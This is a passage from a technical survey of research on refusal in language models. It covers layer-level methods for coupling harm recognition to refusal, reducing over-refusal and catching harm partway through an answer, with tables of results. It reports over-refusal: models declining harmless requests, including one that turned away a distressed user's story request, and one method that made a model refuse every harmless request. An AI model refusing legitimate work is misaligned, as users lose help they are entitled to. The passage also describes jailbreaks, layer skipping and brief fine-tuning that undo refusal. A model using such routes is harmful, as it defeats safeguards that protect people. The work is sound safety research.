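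The method trains the model to raise both signals together. For a harmful request, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the state at the request's last token and the harm direction. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the similarity between the state at the template token after the request and the refusal direction. The training loss is

$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

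with $m = 0.5$. If a request scores 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. On harmless requests, the loss penalizes any positive reading on either direction. The same losses apply to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, which has its own harm and refusal directions. Further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its predictions on harmless requests close to the original ones.

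To choose layers, the method scores each one, with $h$ and $r$ as the harm and refusal directions in the prompt and $h'$ and $r'$ as those in the answer:

$$\text{score} = \left(1 - |\cos(h, r)|\right)\left(1 - |\cos(h', r')|\right)\,|\cos(h, h')|\,|\cos(r, r')|$$

A layer scores well if the harm and refusal directions differ there and each stays similar from prompt to answer. The rule selects layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B, at relative depths of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. But the rule is limited to layers 4 to $n-4$ in a model with $n$ layers, so both selections are the last four layers allowed. Layers after $n-4$ may score even higher.

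Training measures the signals at the selected layers, but it changes weights in other layers too. The method adds 84 million trainable weights to Llama-3.1-8B, which matches the number needed for all 32 layers, so training can also change how earlier layers build the signals. The researchers did not try coupling at other depths, so their results don't show that late layers are the best place for it.

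The table gives results before and after training. Harmfulness is a judge's average score over four jailbreaks, from 0 (declines) to 1 (fully complies). The next two columns show refusals on over-refusal tests.

| Model | Harmfulness | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 to 0.092 | 10.9% to 3.5% | 7.4% to 8.1% | 0.668 to 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 to 0.133 | 9.1% to 2.6% | 9.4% to 4.2% | 0.714 to 0.717 |
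| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 to 0.064 | 4.8% to 6.5% | 2.0% to 7.4% | 0.793 to 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 to 0.148 | 0.4% to 3.5% | 2.7% to 14.8% | 0.798 to 0.785 |

The two smaller models, which were the main test, became much safer with little or no increase in over-refusal. The larger models also became safer but refused more harmless requests. *HARC* describes their over-refusal as close to the baseline, which seems inconsistent with a rise from 2.7% to 14.8%.

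Coupling accounts for only part of the improvement. On three of the jailbreaks, training Llama-3.1-8B without the coupling losses lowered harmfulness from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding them lowered it further, to 0.120. The method helped little against harmful requests disguised as code, where Llama's score fell from 0.350 to 0.290, because these requests raise neither signal in the prompt and so there is little for training to couple.

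The researchers also computed the harm and refusal directions in Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B. In all five families, the two directions separate to some degree during the answer, and each stays broadly similar from prompt to answer. Their separation in the prompt varies more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the prompt directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, without Llama's strong peak at mid-depth. Qwen's separation during the answer is weak, with a similarity of 0.69 at layer 27 compared with 0.27 in Llama. The geometry is therefore only loosely similar across families, and the researchers tested the training itself in only two of the five.

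The coupling is also fragile. Further training on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama-3.1-8B to its original behavior.

### Skipping layers to save computation

Some methods reduce the computation needed to run a model by letting each token skip some layers. *SafeDepth*, from October 2026, shows that this can damage refusal. In its tests, FlexiDepth, a layer-skipping version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave harmful answers to 41.7% of difficult harmful requests, compared with 8.3% for the full model. It also refused more harmless requests on XSTest (12.0%, up from 4.4%), so skipping layers made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

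A probe at layer 16 already detected harm well (AUC 0.946), before most of the skipping began. Yet 62 of 200 harmful requests received harmful answers even though a probe at layer 20 had classified them as harmful.

Skipping a single later layer while the model processed the prompt turned only six refusals into compliance and left 170 unchanged. In one of the six, skipping layer 21 made the model write a fake news report it had otherwise refused to write. Skipping one layer therefore rarely removes a refusal, but skipping several layers at many tokens gives many more chances for this to happen.

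As a remedy, *SafeDepth* proposes a router, a small network that chooses whether to run or skip each layer for each token. The router bases this choice on the token's current state, the layer number, and whether the model is processing the prompt or writing the answer. When it skips a layer, an adapter that takes little compute estimates that layer's output. The model still computes the information that later tokens need for attention.

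The researchers first train the router and adapters to save computation without degrading the text. They then look for harmful answers and reverse the router's choice at one layer for all prompt tokens. If the new answer is safe, they test single tokens at that layer to find which changes matter, and train the router to prefer those changes. They use harmless requests as controls to guard against new refusals.

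The router lowered the rate of harmful answers from FlexiDepth's 41.7% to 30.2% and the rate of refusals on XSTest from 12.0% to 4.0%. Without the safety stage of training, the rates were 46.8% and 15.2%. But the full model was still much safer, and it used less computation on the harmful requests (3.97 trillion operations per response, compared with 5.34 trillion with the router) because its answers were about half as long. On grade-school math problems, the router saved 30% of the computation, but accuracy fell from 70.4% to 66.6%.

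### Reducing over-refusal at a layer chosen by a probe

Methods for reducing over-refusal intervene at very different depths. Maskey and colleagues steered at layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, just before the output. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) traces over-refusal mainly to the middle layers that encode nouns in the request, so it weakens attention heads that react too strongly to those nouns. Selecting heads by their readings at the last token made the model considerably less safe. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) adjusts word probabilities as the model writes, which avoids having to choose a layer.

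Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, use a probe to choose the layer at which to intervene. They study harmless requests that a model refuses more often when the user sounds upset. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered a calm user who asked how to write a story that resembles a deception, but when a user who professed deep distress made the same request, it declined and suggested a mental health professional. Across the test requests, emotional wording raised the over-refusal rate from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B.

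At each layer, Miao and colleagues train a probe to distinguish requests that the model refuses from requests that it answers. The probes do best at layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 25 in Qwen3-8B, both at a relative depth of about 0.71. At that layer, the researchers select the 32 sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with the probe's direction. They measure how these features change, on average, between calm and emotional versions of a request, and convert the change into a vector $v$. The intervention subtracts this vector from the state $x$ at the answer boundary:

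$$x' = x - \rho v$$

With $\rho = 1$, which subtracts the measured change once, over-refusal fell only to 18.8% in Llama and 18.0% in Qwen. The main results use $\rho = 20$ for Llama and $\rho = 10$ for Qwen, which lowered both rates to 7.3%. For Llama, this is well below the 17.2% for calm requests, so the stronger edit must reduce refusal in general, not just undo the effect of emotion. Llama still complied with none of the harmful requests, while Qwen's compliance rate rose from 0.5% to 2.1%.

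They also tried the same edit at two other layers:

| Layer edited | Over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Chosen by probe | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Adjacent layer | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Final layer | 16.2% | 24.5% |

The edit worked poorly at the final layer, which suggests that it needs later layers to turn it into an answer. The exact layer hardly mattered in Llama, but moving the edit by one layer in Qwen lost more than a third of the benefit. The comparison leaves out the middle layers, where steering often works well, so a layer with a lower probe score could still be a better place to intervene.

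### Reusing recognition partway through an answer

Some interventions change the text instead of a layer's state. For example, Weng and colleagues' system adds reminders to requests. *Any-Depth Alignment* changes the text in the middle of an answer, because a chat model that has begun a harmful answer usually continues it.

The method takes the template markers that open the assistant's turn and inserts them again partway through an answer. In safety training, refusals come directly after these markers, so the model has learned to refuse at that point. Attention at the reinserted markers can draw on the harmful text written so far as well as the request. The model then often refuses, even if it did not detect the harm in the original prompt.

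One version needs no training. The software pauses the answer at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and inserts the markers into a copy of the conversation, where the model writes up to 20 tokens. If they contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and resumes the original answer.

A second version replaces the trial continuation with a linear probe on the state at the inserted markers. These probes were more than 99.5% accurate across model families and beat probes on the last token of the answer at every layer, so here the choice of token matters more than the choice of layer. *HARC* partly supports the idea that models recognize harm as they write it. It found strong harm signals during harmful answers, even for one kind of jailbreak that had hidden the harm in the prompt.

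The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B on answers that already contained 500 harmful tokens. On four benchmarks, the unmodified model refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time. The first version raised this to between 79% and 94%, and the probe version raised it to at least 99.7%. In a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, the first version did much worse, but the probe still detected nearly all the harm. The model's internal state therefore distinguished harmful text even when the model did not refuse.

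The probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests, and the trial continuations wrongly flagged 6.2%. Neither version can correct the model's own refusals, and Gemma refused 14.0% of the same requests on its own. Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the answer's length. Some harmful text may still reach the user between checks.

### Practical rules

Edits to a model's evidence of harm work best in the layers before the model decides whether to refuse. When Reblitz-Richardson removed evidence of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, and when Liu and colleagues copied refusing states into Qwen2.5-7B, changes that worked in earlier layers lost most or all of their effect in later ones. Edits to the refusal signal itself can still work later. Late-layer steering and the emotion edit both reduced over-refusal in Llama at layer 22 or later. In a reasoning model, an edit at the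 end of the prompt may not last, because the reasoning can still change the outcome.

The best layer should be measured again for each checkpoint and judged by the model's written answers as well as by a probe. Armstrong and colleagues chose half depth before their main experiments and had to make an exception for Qwen2.5-72B. Directions also shift during training, which is why *HARC* recomputes them every 200 steps. A combination of methods that works on one model may not work on another. Adding preference training after the coupling lowered harmfulness from 0.092 to 0.015 in Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 0.133 to 0.260 in Qwen2.5-7B.

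Tests of an intervention should cover harmless requests, general ability and fluency as well as harmful requests. RepBend, a method that *HARC* used for comparison, had the lowest harmfulness score in Qwen2.5-7B (0.019) but made the model refuse every harmless request in both over-refusal tests. When Miao and colleagues applied their edit without restricting it to the selected features, over-refusal in Llama fell to 1.6%, but the model's score on a four-option knowledge test also fell, from 58.4% to 24.1%, about what random guessing would give.

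A model that stops answering may not be refusing properly. When Liu and colleagues tested instructed refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, copying states from runs where the model refused stopped every correct answer, but only 17% of the outputs were refusals. Strengthening the last expert block in Sarvam-30B likewise damaged the model's text without producing clean refusals.

Developers should retest safety whenever the computation per token changes, even if general ability holds up. *SafeDepth* evaluated a version of Qwen2.5-7B that skips whole layers. Its math accuracy was 72.0%, slightly above the original's 70.7%, but its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark was 81.1%, compared with the original's 4.4%. Some of that increase may come from the training that taught the model to skip layers. In recurrent-depth models, training at random depths partly restored refusal at shallow depths, so developers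 should train and test at every depth they plan to offer.
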